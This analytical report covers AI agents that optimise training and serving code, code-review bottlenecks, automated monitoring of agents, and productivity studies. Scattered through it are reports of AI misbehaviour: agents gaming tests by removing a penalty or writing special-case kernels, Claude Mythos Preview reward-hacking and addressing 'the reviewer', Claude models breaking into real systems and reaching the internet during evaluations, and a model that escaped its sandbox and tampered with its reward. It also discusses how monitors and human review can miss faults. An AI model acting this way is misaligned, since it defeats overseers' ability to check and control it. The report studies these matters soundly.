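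Of the 44 results that did not succeed, 35 ran correctly but gained 10% or less, and nine scored zero. Four of those nine did not start properly, four failed a quality gate, and one broke the rules. In that case, Seed Evolving removed a speech generator's penalty on repeated sounds. The speech still passed the automatic test, but a reviewer rejected the change because it altered the task.

The success count may be slightly too high. Wu and colleagues inspected the submissions and found no new optimization in 26 of them, including seven of the 86 successes. They note that a system can beat the recorded baseline without improving on the agent's actual starting point. Excluding those seven would lower the success rate from 66% to 61%.

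### The four training tasks

Two of the training tasks use reinforcement learning, one on mathematics problems and the other on geometry problems with images. The third is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. In the fourth, distillation, a small model generates text and learns from a larger model's scores for each token.

| Task | Chips | Baseline steps per hour | Share of hardware limit | Largest speedup within the limit |
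|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on mathematics, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 5.9 | 36% | 2.7× |
| RL on geometry images, Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 | 4.5 | 61% | 1.6× |
| Fine-tuning, MiMo-7B-RL | 8 | 1,472 | 66% | 1.5× |
| Distillation, Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-8B | 16 | 53.8 | 68% | 1.5× |

A step in the mathematics task takes about ten minutes. It includes 4,096 rollouts, their grading, every update to the weights and the transfer of new weights to the rollout engine.

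Three of the four training systems started at over 60% of their estimated limit, while the typical serving system started at about 20%. Agents had less room to improve the training systems, and they seem to have succeeded less often. The paper's results tables combine training with serving, but its list of changes allows a rough estimate of their separate success rates. Seven successful submissions changed how training uses memory, so at least seven of the 26 training results succeeded. Six submissions that adjusted the size of training's small batches gained 10% or less, and three more training submissions did not pass their gates. That leaves at most 17 successes, so the success rate was between 27% and 65% for training, compared with 66% to 76% for serving.

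Training submissions also failed their quality checks more often than serving submissions did (three of 26, compared with one of 104). The numbers are small, but they fit the earlier point that a training system can run normally while the model learns the wrong thing.

### Checking that a faster trainer teaches the same thing

The training gates described earlier use a fixed set of stored examples, because new rollouts would make even two runs of the same code differ. The original trainer and the agent's version start from the same weights and process the same examples, and the test compares their loss and gradient norm at every update.

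The gradient norm measures how strongly the examples push the model to change. If g₁ to gₙ are the gradients of the n weights, then

gradient norm = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²).

The tolerances given earlier are 2% for the loss and 15% for the gradient norm, so if the original loss was 0.500, the new loss must be between 0.490 and 0.510. Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a faulty update should affect later losses even if its own loss looked right. The mathematics replay covers 64 updates, the fine-tuning replay 16, and the distillation replay 8.

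Checking the gradient norm can expose shortcuts that are not visible in the loss. In the fine-tuning task, for example, the model also learns to predict tokens further ahead. An agent could save time by dropping this extra objective, and the main loss might look normal for a while, but the gradient would change immediately. Wu and colleagues tested their gates on deliberately broken trainers, including one without the extra objective, one that never updated the weights and one with the wrong learning rate.

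Qwen3.8-Max's submission for this task shows why the gate matters. It ran 1.25 times as fast as the baseline, which would cut training time by a fifth, but it failed the gate and scored zero. Someone who saw only the timing would have had no reason to reject it, because the hardware limit allows a speedup of 1.5×. Wu and colleagues do not report which number was outside its tolerance, so the change might have damaged the model or only altered the rounding a little too much.

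The geometry task has a stricter gate with seven measurements. One of them isolates the penalty that keeps the model close to its original version. Results between a clear pass and a clear failure get no credit.

A replay on frozen inputs does not generate new rollouts, so it can't catch faults such as a rollout engine that keeps using old weights. The gradient norm measures only the gradient's size, so two gradients that point in different directions can have the same norm. A laboratory would need longer comparisons before it used a change tested this way in an expensive run.

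### Why whole systems improved when single kernels did not

Different baselines may explain why agents made these gains but did worse on the kernel benchmarks. There, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 0.88 times PyTorch's speed, agents struggled against production kernels in Atrex-Bench, and their gains in FastKernels mostly disappeared inside complete models. NVIDIA's engineers have tuned the matrix routines behind PyTorch for years, while a public recipe has to suit many users and may fit a particular workload badly.

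Agents in RSIBench-Infra could also leave a good kernel alone and improve something else, whereas a kernel benchmark requires a replacement even where the original is hard to beat. The 0.88× average also came from an older model, GPT-5.5, writing kernels without any feedback, while GPT-6 Astra could test its changes for hours.

The weaker baselines limit how far the results apply to frontier laboratories, whose engineers have probably already made many of these improvements, especially those that only require changing a setting. A company that runs open models from public recipes could expect more of the benefit.

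Most of the language-model tests also ran only one to four requests at a time. At that load the chip has spare arithmetic capacity, which speculative decoding can use to check guessed tokens. An RL pipeline often generates hundreds of rollouts at once, which leaves less spare capacity, so speculative decoding would probably help less there.

Each model attempted each task only once, so chance could easily explain the difference between 14 and 12 successes. Chance could also affect whether a training result exceeded 1.10×, because rollout lengths vary and the distillation baseline was measured only once.

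### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic repeats a smaller test with every model release, which makes it useful for tracking progress. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 reached an average speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

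Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports higher values and introduces a harder version that starts from already optimized code.

| Model | Original test | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | about 3× | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 52× | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.67× | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.61× | 8.36× |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.54× | 14.19× |

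Anthropic warns that these figures are not real-world training speedups, because they depend on how much the starting code can be improved. The training systems in RSIBench-Infra could speed up by at most 1.5 to 2.7 times before reaching their estimated hardware limits, so a 52-fold gain would be impossible there without changing the computation itself. Even the "already optimized" code in Anthropic's harder test must have been far from its limit if Claude could make it 14 times as fast.

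Very large speedup figures can also exaggerate the progress between models. A 3× speedup removes 67% of the original running time, and a 52× speedup removes 98%. Going from 52× to 70× removes only another 0.5% of the original time. That last step may still require considerable skill because the easiest improvements have already been made, but it would hardly matter to someone waiting for the job.

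The comparison with a person is also limited, because it shows how long a skilled researcher needs to reach 4× but not how far that researcher could get in a week. Still, every model had the same starting code and checks, so the rise from 3× to 52× is good evidence that Claude became much better at this kind of work within a year.

Claude has also done well on a less routine problem that came with a score. In April 2026, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.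 Despite the high score, the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### Research questions without a score

Many research projects have no score to improve, so a researcher has to decide what would count as an answer and when to abandon an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this kind of work by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not look up the answers, and the original authors graded the papers the agents wrote.

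Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two questions for up to six days each. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables no longer resembles its training data. For each question, Claude had $3,000 for its own use and a separate GPU budget. It could start other agents to help and request reviews from several AI tools.

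The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with code to reproduce the results. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the agent found and fixed the fault. The only technical problem that required a person was a bug in OpenClaw, the program that ran the agents. Nine of 11 colleagues who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. However, one agent saved an access token in its code repository, a security lapse that a reviewer should catch.

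The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They considered the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but found the experiments poorly chosen and the conclusions unsupported. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches to detecting changed data and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It then argued that no detector of this kind could work, which one of the human authors called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

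More feedback did not solve the problem. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. A researcher might have started again with a different approach, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. By contrast, a faster time in RSIBench-Infra shows that an agent's change helped, and the agent can build on it.

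Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent program, to check whether OpenClaw had limited the earlier agents. This agent used real examples of changed data, whereas Claude had used mostly artificial ones. But it spent most of its money before it began testing a promising method at scale, and its paper again lacked a new contribution.

The study has clear weaknesses. It covers only two papers, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. The agents had days to do the work, while the original researchers had months. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design and interpretation. The scores were low enough that a somewhat kinder grader would probably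 have rejected the papers too, but newer models might do better.

A laboratory could also benefit from agents that can't do open-ended research, because its researchers could choose the questions and leave the experiments to the agents. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined scores.

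## What human approval involves, and what studies of code review find

The agents in these evaluations worked alone for hours, but people had chosen the tasks, written the tests and defined success. In a company, human approval depends on the same work and also on reading the code. Agents have made it much harder to find time for that reading.

### Five tasks behind one approval

People can protect a training system by choosing the objective, specifying the tests, reading the change, judging the measurements and authorising deployment. The table lists one failure each task can prevent.

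| Task | New kernel | RL grader | Cluster-wide configuration change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the objective | Effort spent on a kernel that takes little of the total time | Reward for behaviour nobody wants | Faster start-up at the expense of isolation |
| Specifying tests | Wrong results for some input sizes | Wrong answers that pass | Settings that work on one machine and fail on others |
| Reading the change | Special cases written for the test | Checks that a model can get around | A setting that reaches more jobs than intended |
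| Judging the measurements | A speedup over a slow baseline | Rising reward from an exploit | Fewer errors because logging stopped |
| Authorising deployment | Conflicts with other kernels in the full model | Days of training on bad grades | A crash of every job at once |

Reviewers can check a kernel mainly through tests and measurements. The ReLU shortcut's impossible speed, for example, was enough to expose it. If the tests are good, reading every line of a generated kernel may be a poor use of an expert's time.

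A grader can run exactly as written and still reward the wrong behavior, so the choice of objective matters more than whether the code runs correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview. The model got a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. It also began to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Someone who read only the grader's code might have found no mistake in it. Anthropic's staff noticed the problem in what the model wrote, went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the environments before resuming training.

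A configuration change may be a single line that takes seconds to read, but a reviewer can learn little from it because its effect depends on everything already running on the cluster. The debugging flag that crashed Anthropic's training jobs was one such setting. The best protection for these changes is a staged deployment that a person can halt.

Sometimes the only adequate check is to test the live system. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security evaluations. An outside tester had mistakenly left its environment connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude it had no internet access. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration. It now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and to first have the model try to escape the sandbox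 under close human supervision.

### Reading time as the limit

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that human code review had become a new bottleneck at the company, whose engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It described this as a case of Amdahl's law. If an engineer used to spend one hour of an eight-hour day on review, reading eight times as much code with equal care would take the whole day. The engineer could not review any more than that, even if agents did all the other work instantly. If the engineer still spends only one hour on review, code that used to get an hour of attention gets seven and a half minutes.

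The example does not account for code that is quick to read, such as repetitive tests, and Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the rise in productivity. But it also leaves out a change that makes review harder. When engineers wrote their own code, they understood it before a colleague saw it, so the review was a second human check. If an agent wrote the code and the engineer only skimmed it, the colleague may be the first person to read it carefully.

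Anthropic expects that once AI writes code as well as people do, people will stop writing it and only review it. Many of its staff believe AI-written code is already about as good as human code. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An engineer in that position can still approve changes, but has less knowledge to judge them with.

### A company that doubled its output of changes

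The most detailed measurements of review under this kind of pressure come from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company sells customer-support software and doesn't limit its developers' spending on AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told developers to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

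They reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then about 90% of all pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored changes.

AI probably caused only part of the rise. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began to use AI, and used coworkers' output in the same months to adjust for company-wide trends. Its main estimate is that AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase in output at the April 2026 level of use. Two stricter methods gave an average effect of only 14 to 18%, with weak statistical support, though the researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with experience.

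The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. That makes the productivity figures more credible, but the larger pull requests also gave reviewers more to read. Total volume rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes on average.

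The company did not keep up by reading faster. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying the human-review shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra changes went:

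| Human review | Per 100 changes before | Same period, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more changes than before, but most of the additional changes received no human comments. The number that a person approved without comment nearly tripled, and the number that no second person reviewed grew ninefold. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. For those, the only human decision may have been the developer's decision to submit the change.

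A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and had nothing to add, particularly if an AI reviewer had already pointed out the problems. But the typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study while their silent approvals roughly doubled, which suggests that detailed review had reached a limit.

AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reviewers engaged more closely, though the AI-labelled changes may also have been harder in ways the adjustment missed.

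The company's overall merge times hid the delay. Among merged changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, at least 114 hours at its peak and at least 73 hours in 2026. For all merged changes, the same threshold peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more changes skipped detailed review.

The available measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, but the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Developers may have abandoned some of those changes themselves.

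These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality at this company, but similar results from a training system would be weaker evidence. Engineers undo a change only after someone notices that it did harm, and a web service usually produces complaints or error messages when it fails. An RL pipeline that drops some rewards produces neither, so its reversal rate could stay low while the model learned the wrong thing.

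### How reviewers treat agents' code

Maintainers do not accept agents' changes automatically. Earlier studies summarised by He and colleagues found that agents' pull requests merge faster than people's but less often. At the company, AI-authored changes merged as often as others and took longer. One plausible reason for the difference is that each of the company's changes came from a colleague who knew the codebase and could discard bad attempts before asking for review. An open-source maintainer may receive a change from a stranger who doesn't know the codebase and hasn't filtered out bad attempts.

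A change can pass its tests and still deserve rejection, as with the speech generator that lacked its repetition penalty and the unnecessary kernels for simple additions. Tests do not measure whether a change belongs in the codebase or whether another engineer could modify it a year later.

Research on that last question is divided. He and colleagues cite studies in which AI-generated code made future changes take more work, was rewritten more often and left maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI help than extending other code. If AI-generated code does make maintenance harder, some of the extra work will fall on reviewers, who also learn what the codebase contains by reading colleagues' changes and are less prepared for the next change each time they skip one.

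Reviewers may also trust the code too much. Older research on automation, which He and colleagues cite, found that people come to rely too heavily on machines when they can't keep up with what they supervise. Experience can also make reviewers too trusting. If one change in 200 has a serious fault, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 99.5% of the time. Their record will look almost the same as a careful reviewer's until a fault causes visible damage.

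### What an automated reviewer adds

At Anthropic, Claude now reviews proposed code changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they can merge. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

All of those bugs had passed the tests and reviews in place at the time, so catching a third of them would have been a real gain. But the result supports adding an automated reviewer to human review, not replacing human reviewers, because the sample excludes every bug that people caught before it could cause an incident, and Claude might have missed many of those.

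It also leaves out bugs that never caused an incident. A fault that makes a model slightly worse at mathematics, or wastes a tenth of a cluster's time, may never appear in an incident report. The result is for a public website, and Anthropic has not given a comparable figure for kernels, graders or training software.

The share of bugs caught doesn't measure false alarms either, which largely determine whether engineers heed warnings. Suppose 30 of 10,000 changes contain a bug that would cause an incident, and the reviewer catches ten of them. If it also flags 2% of the harmless changes, it produces about 200 false alarms, and one warning in 21 is real. If it flags 10% of them, about one warning in 100 is real. An engineer who has dismissed 50 false warnings may well dismiss the real one, and the retrospective test can't show how engineers would have responded.

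Anthropic describes the old bugs as mistakes by some of the best engineers in the field. The automated reviewer now reads mostly code that Claude wrote. A model may overlook the same things when it reviews as when it writes, so its success with people's mistakes may not carry over to its own. Adding a second reviewer model from a different developer could reduce that risk, if the two models miss different mistakes.

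### Oversight of what agents do

Code review covers the changes an agent proposes to the codebase. While working, the agent also runs commands, reads files, starts jobs and contacts other machines, and these actions may not appear in the final change. An agent could copy a password or delete someone's data and then submit a good kernel. Conversely, a system that monitors for dangerous commands can miss a faulty grader, because writing one looks like ordinary programming. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report accordingly lists the monitoring of pull requests and of Claude Code sessions as separate safeguards.

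In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on this second kind of oversight. According to the newspaper Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total.

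People could not do this job. At ten seconds per decision, a billion decisions would take 2.8 million hours, or a month of full-time work for about 17,000 people.

A separate system later reads transcripts of the agents' work, partly to find problems that develop slowly or across several agents. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the system flags one or two in every thousand transcripts. This implies that it processes 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people see about one in every 1 to 2 million.

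Fifty cases a week is ten per working day, few enough for a small team to investigate each one thoroughly. The protection then depends on whether the automated stages choose the right 50. If the team can handle no more than 50, a week with 100 serious cases would leave half of them unread even if the ranking were perfect.

The low blocking rate could mean that Claude rarely attempts anything harmful or that the monitor rarely detects harm. To show which, Anthropic would need to publish how often the monitor stops actions known to be harmful, for example in staged tests, and how many of the 21,000 blocks were mistakes.

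The monitor that checked every action also covered only the agents connected to it. Anthropic says in its August post that its monitoring largely did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the later search for models that had reached the open internet. Anthropic flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for closer review and did not find a January incident until August. A full record of an agent's actions makes such a search possible, but this one came seven months too late to stop the agent.

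### Safeguard or formality

The strongest evidence that human approval still protects training comes from Anthropic's RL environments in spring 2026. Automated systems reviewed the environments before and during training runs, and a person had to decide what to do about each one flagged. According to Anthropic, its teams were by then producing environments faster than those systems could vet them, and faulty ones began to appear faster than staff could remove or repair them.

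Anthropic also found that some runs had trained on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Staff traced the error to several misconfigurations in the RL software, and found other problems in code that had become messy.

In April the company froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the software around an agreed specification, and environment owners tested and repaired their own environments. The review flagged over 10% of the environments in use for exploits, broken tasks or misconfiguration. These could return to training only after they were fixed and passed a new review.

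Anthropic then tested what such faults can do to a model by training one on 80 real environments known to allow cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The experiment used a far higher concentration of faulty environments than a normal run would, so it does not show how much harm a few of them do. But it suggests that a person who keeps a bad grader out of training can prevent harmful behavior as well as a wasted run.

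Human reviewers can also make outcomes worse. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from an automated system as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is tightening its rules for dismissing a warning.

Anthropic reports that its staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. We would expect fewer interventions if Claude needed less correction, but also if people had stopped watching closely. The higher success rate helps rule out the second explanation only if whoever judged the sessions could recognise hidden faults.

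On balance, the evidence supports approval as a safeguard when someone has the time and authority to stop the work, as Anthropic's staff did in February and April. The evidence is much weaker for routine approval of individual changes, where the number of changes has grown faster than the number of reviewers. A sign-off rule like Together AI's gives someone the power to refuse a change but doesn't ensure that anyone has read it.

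A laboratory could measure the difference by testing its reviewers with deliberately broken code, as Wu and colleagues tested their quality gates. It could slip faults such as a missing checkpoint check or a grader that passes wrong answers into the normal review queue, keep them out of real runs, and count how many the reviewers approve. The test would need a fair number of faults to be informative. Even if reviewers caught all of 20 planted faults, they might still miss up to about 14% of such faults, at the 95% confidence level.

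## Surveys, productivity experiments and laboratories' own measurements

A laboratory that has agents write its training code wants better models sooner, and more merged code is only a means to that. Three quantities help to show how far the agents have brought it. The share of work is how much of the job AI does in place of people. Output is how much each person produces, and uplift is how many times more they produce with AI than without it. Pace is how quickly the company's models improve. Published figures for Anthropic cover all three, two of them from the company itself and the third from the outside evaluator METR:

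| Quantity | Figure for Anthropic | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work | Claude wrote over 80% of merged lines | May 2026 |
| Output per person | About 4×, by research staff's own estimate | March 2026 |
| Pace of progress | About 1.9× the rate before October 2025, by METR's estimate | October 2026 |

### How much of the work AI does

Before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. Anthropic now puts Claude's share of lines merged to production at over 80%. The company considers this figure conservative because its attribution software misses some of Claude's work, and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated rather than people. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experiments.

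Google has announced shares of 25%, then 50%, then 75% of its new code. Such a share doesn't tell us how much more code a company produces. If AI writes a share a of the total and people still write as much as they used to, then

total output = old output / (1 − a).

On that assumption, Google's three shares would mean 1.33, 2 and 4 times as much code as before. But if AI only writes code that people would otherwise have written, the same shares could occur with no extra code.

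For Anthropic, both Claude's share of the code and the total output per engineer are public. If a fifth of the eightfold output per engineer described earlier did not come from Claude, that remainder would be 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. It seems unlikely that people now write more code by hand than they did then, especially since one employee reports having written none for about five months. Much of the remainder is probably generated code or work by Claude that the tracing missed, so Claude's true share may well be closer to the leaders' figure of 90%.

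Counting lines of code also leaves out much of research, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic drew on internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude models made most of the ratings.

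| Automation level | Division of labour | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | No AI, or less help than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | 64 to 74% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution alone | None |

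The range for AL3 follows from Anthropic's statement that over 90% of the work is at AL3 or above. In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work, so the share at AL4 rose more than 26-fold in six months. Claude probably did not improve that much. When most work is just below the boundary between two levels, a moderate improvement can move much of it to the higher level at once. Distinguishing close direction from supervision also requires judgement, and a supervisor may read everything or very little.

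Claude rates its own contribution, which is a weakness, although it would distort the trend only if the ratings became more generous over time. The result also depends on how the index weights tasks, because a hundred routine fixes may matter less than one decision about the next training run. Campbell (2026) notes in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that other developers could reproduce the index with outside validation. Until some do, nobody can say whether 26% is high for a frontier laboratory.

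### How much more each person produces

Anthropic says its eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The company does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, so they have no direct reason to pad their code, but an agent may still use 200 lines where a careful engineer would have used 50.

Asking people about their output avoids that problem. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams to compare what they produced with Claude Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without any AI model. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which excludes work like the 800 API fixes that nobody would have done by hand. The median answer was about 4×.

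Anthropic believes the true uplift was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the wording or their own biases, and earlier research by METR shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic survey, used in the company's February risk report, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR cited the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

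Even an honest respondent to such a survey would also find the comparison hard to make. Someone who has worked with agents for a year has to imagine doing this month's work without them, but without agents they would have planned the month differently. They may also more easily remember the afternoon when Claude finished a week's work than the afternoons they spent correcting it.

Epoch AI has tried a different unit, engineer time, for measuring changes to OpenAI's public Codex repository. It had three frontier models estimate how long one experienced engineer, working without AI, would need to reproduce each of 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026. Under this measure, a padded change counts for no more than a compact one with the same effect. However, the models' errors may carry over into the estimates, and the time a change would take a person does not necessarily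 reflect its economic value.

### What METR found when it timed developers

Timing people at work with and without AI should give a better answer than asking them. METR did this with 16 developers and 246 tasks between February and June 2025, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers worked on mature open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

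With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. Dubach points out that the developers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster. If their speed without AI was 1, they thought it had risen to 1.2 when it had fallen to 1/1.19 = 0.84, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their 4× would be about 2.8×. Nobody has measured the staff's error, and it could be smaller or much larger.

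METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger group, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). The 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84× |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22× |
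| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04× |

Both newer intervals include zero, so the raw data do not establish a speedup for either group. METR also considers the data an unreliable guide to the current effect, mainly because more developers declined to take part, not wanting to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably increased refusals.

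Of the developers who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20 hours alone. If a developer has one such task and nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, all ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a speedup of 1.9×. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task, the trial measures no speedup.

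Developers working with several agents often turned to another task while an agent worked on the first, and some found it hard to say how much time each task had taken. The quality of other developers' work differed between the tasks done with AI and those done without it, with more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

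METR thinks its new estimates are probably a lower bound, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. That seems right, given the direction of the biases it describes. The earlier finding of a 19% slowdown remains sound for skilled developers working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, but it is weak evidence about agents that can work for hours. The finding that those developers wrongly believed they had sped up remains more relevant, because every later survey relies on the same kind of self-assessment.

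A better trial would have to prevent developers from withholding individual tasks. METR could do this by assigning each developer to work either with AI or without it for the whole trial, but more people would then probably refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR could instead give everyone the same fixed tasks, but those might not resemble the developers' real work. It is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

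### From more code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined how much of the extra code produced with AI tools reaches users. They combined public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers' work from 2022 to 2026 with Microsoft's internal data on who had started using which AI tool.

Demirer and colleagues compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with current-year developers who had no recorded subscription could have hidden part of the effect, because some of those developers might have been using AI privately. They also matched the two groups on their activity in the preceding 12 weeks, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. This design is weaker than random assignment, since a person may adopt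 an agent just as an ambitious project begins, but it covers far more people than METR's trials and nobody had to give up AI.

After developers had adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone), their output compared with the level expected without AI was:

| Measure | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
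| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code, raised the number of lines of code by 741%, to 8.4 times the old level, which is close to Anthropic's eightfold increase. On GitHub, this came with 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. Anthropic counts only merged code, which has passed at least some review, so its lines probably contain less waste. Still, the comparison shows that an eightfold rise in lines is a poor measure of finished work.

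Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss along the way to the stages people still carry out, including review. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which is low enough that extra code cannot easily make up for a shortage of people's time at the next stage.

Even released software may go unused. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, more new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to discover them, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

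The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, which includes nearly all the code that trains frontier models. A laboratory can use a faster kernel the day it merges, without releasing it or finding a customer. But the laboratory still needs people to decide which experiments to run, and it needs chips to run them. The share of coding work that fails to produce results could therefore be smaller or larger than on GitHub.

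### Choosing the next step

As agents take on more of the work, people may mainly decide what to do next. Anthropic tested how well its models make such decisions, using real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session off course for a while. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, then judged whether the proposed step or the researcher's was better.

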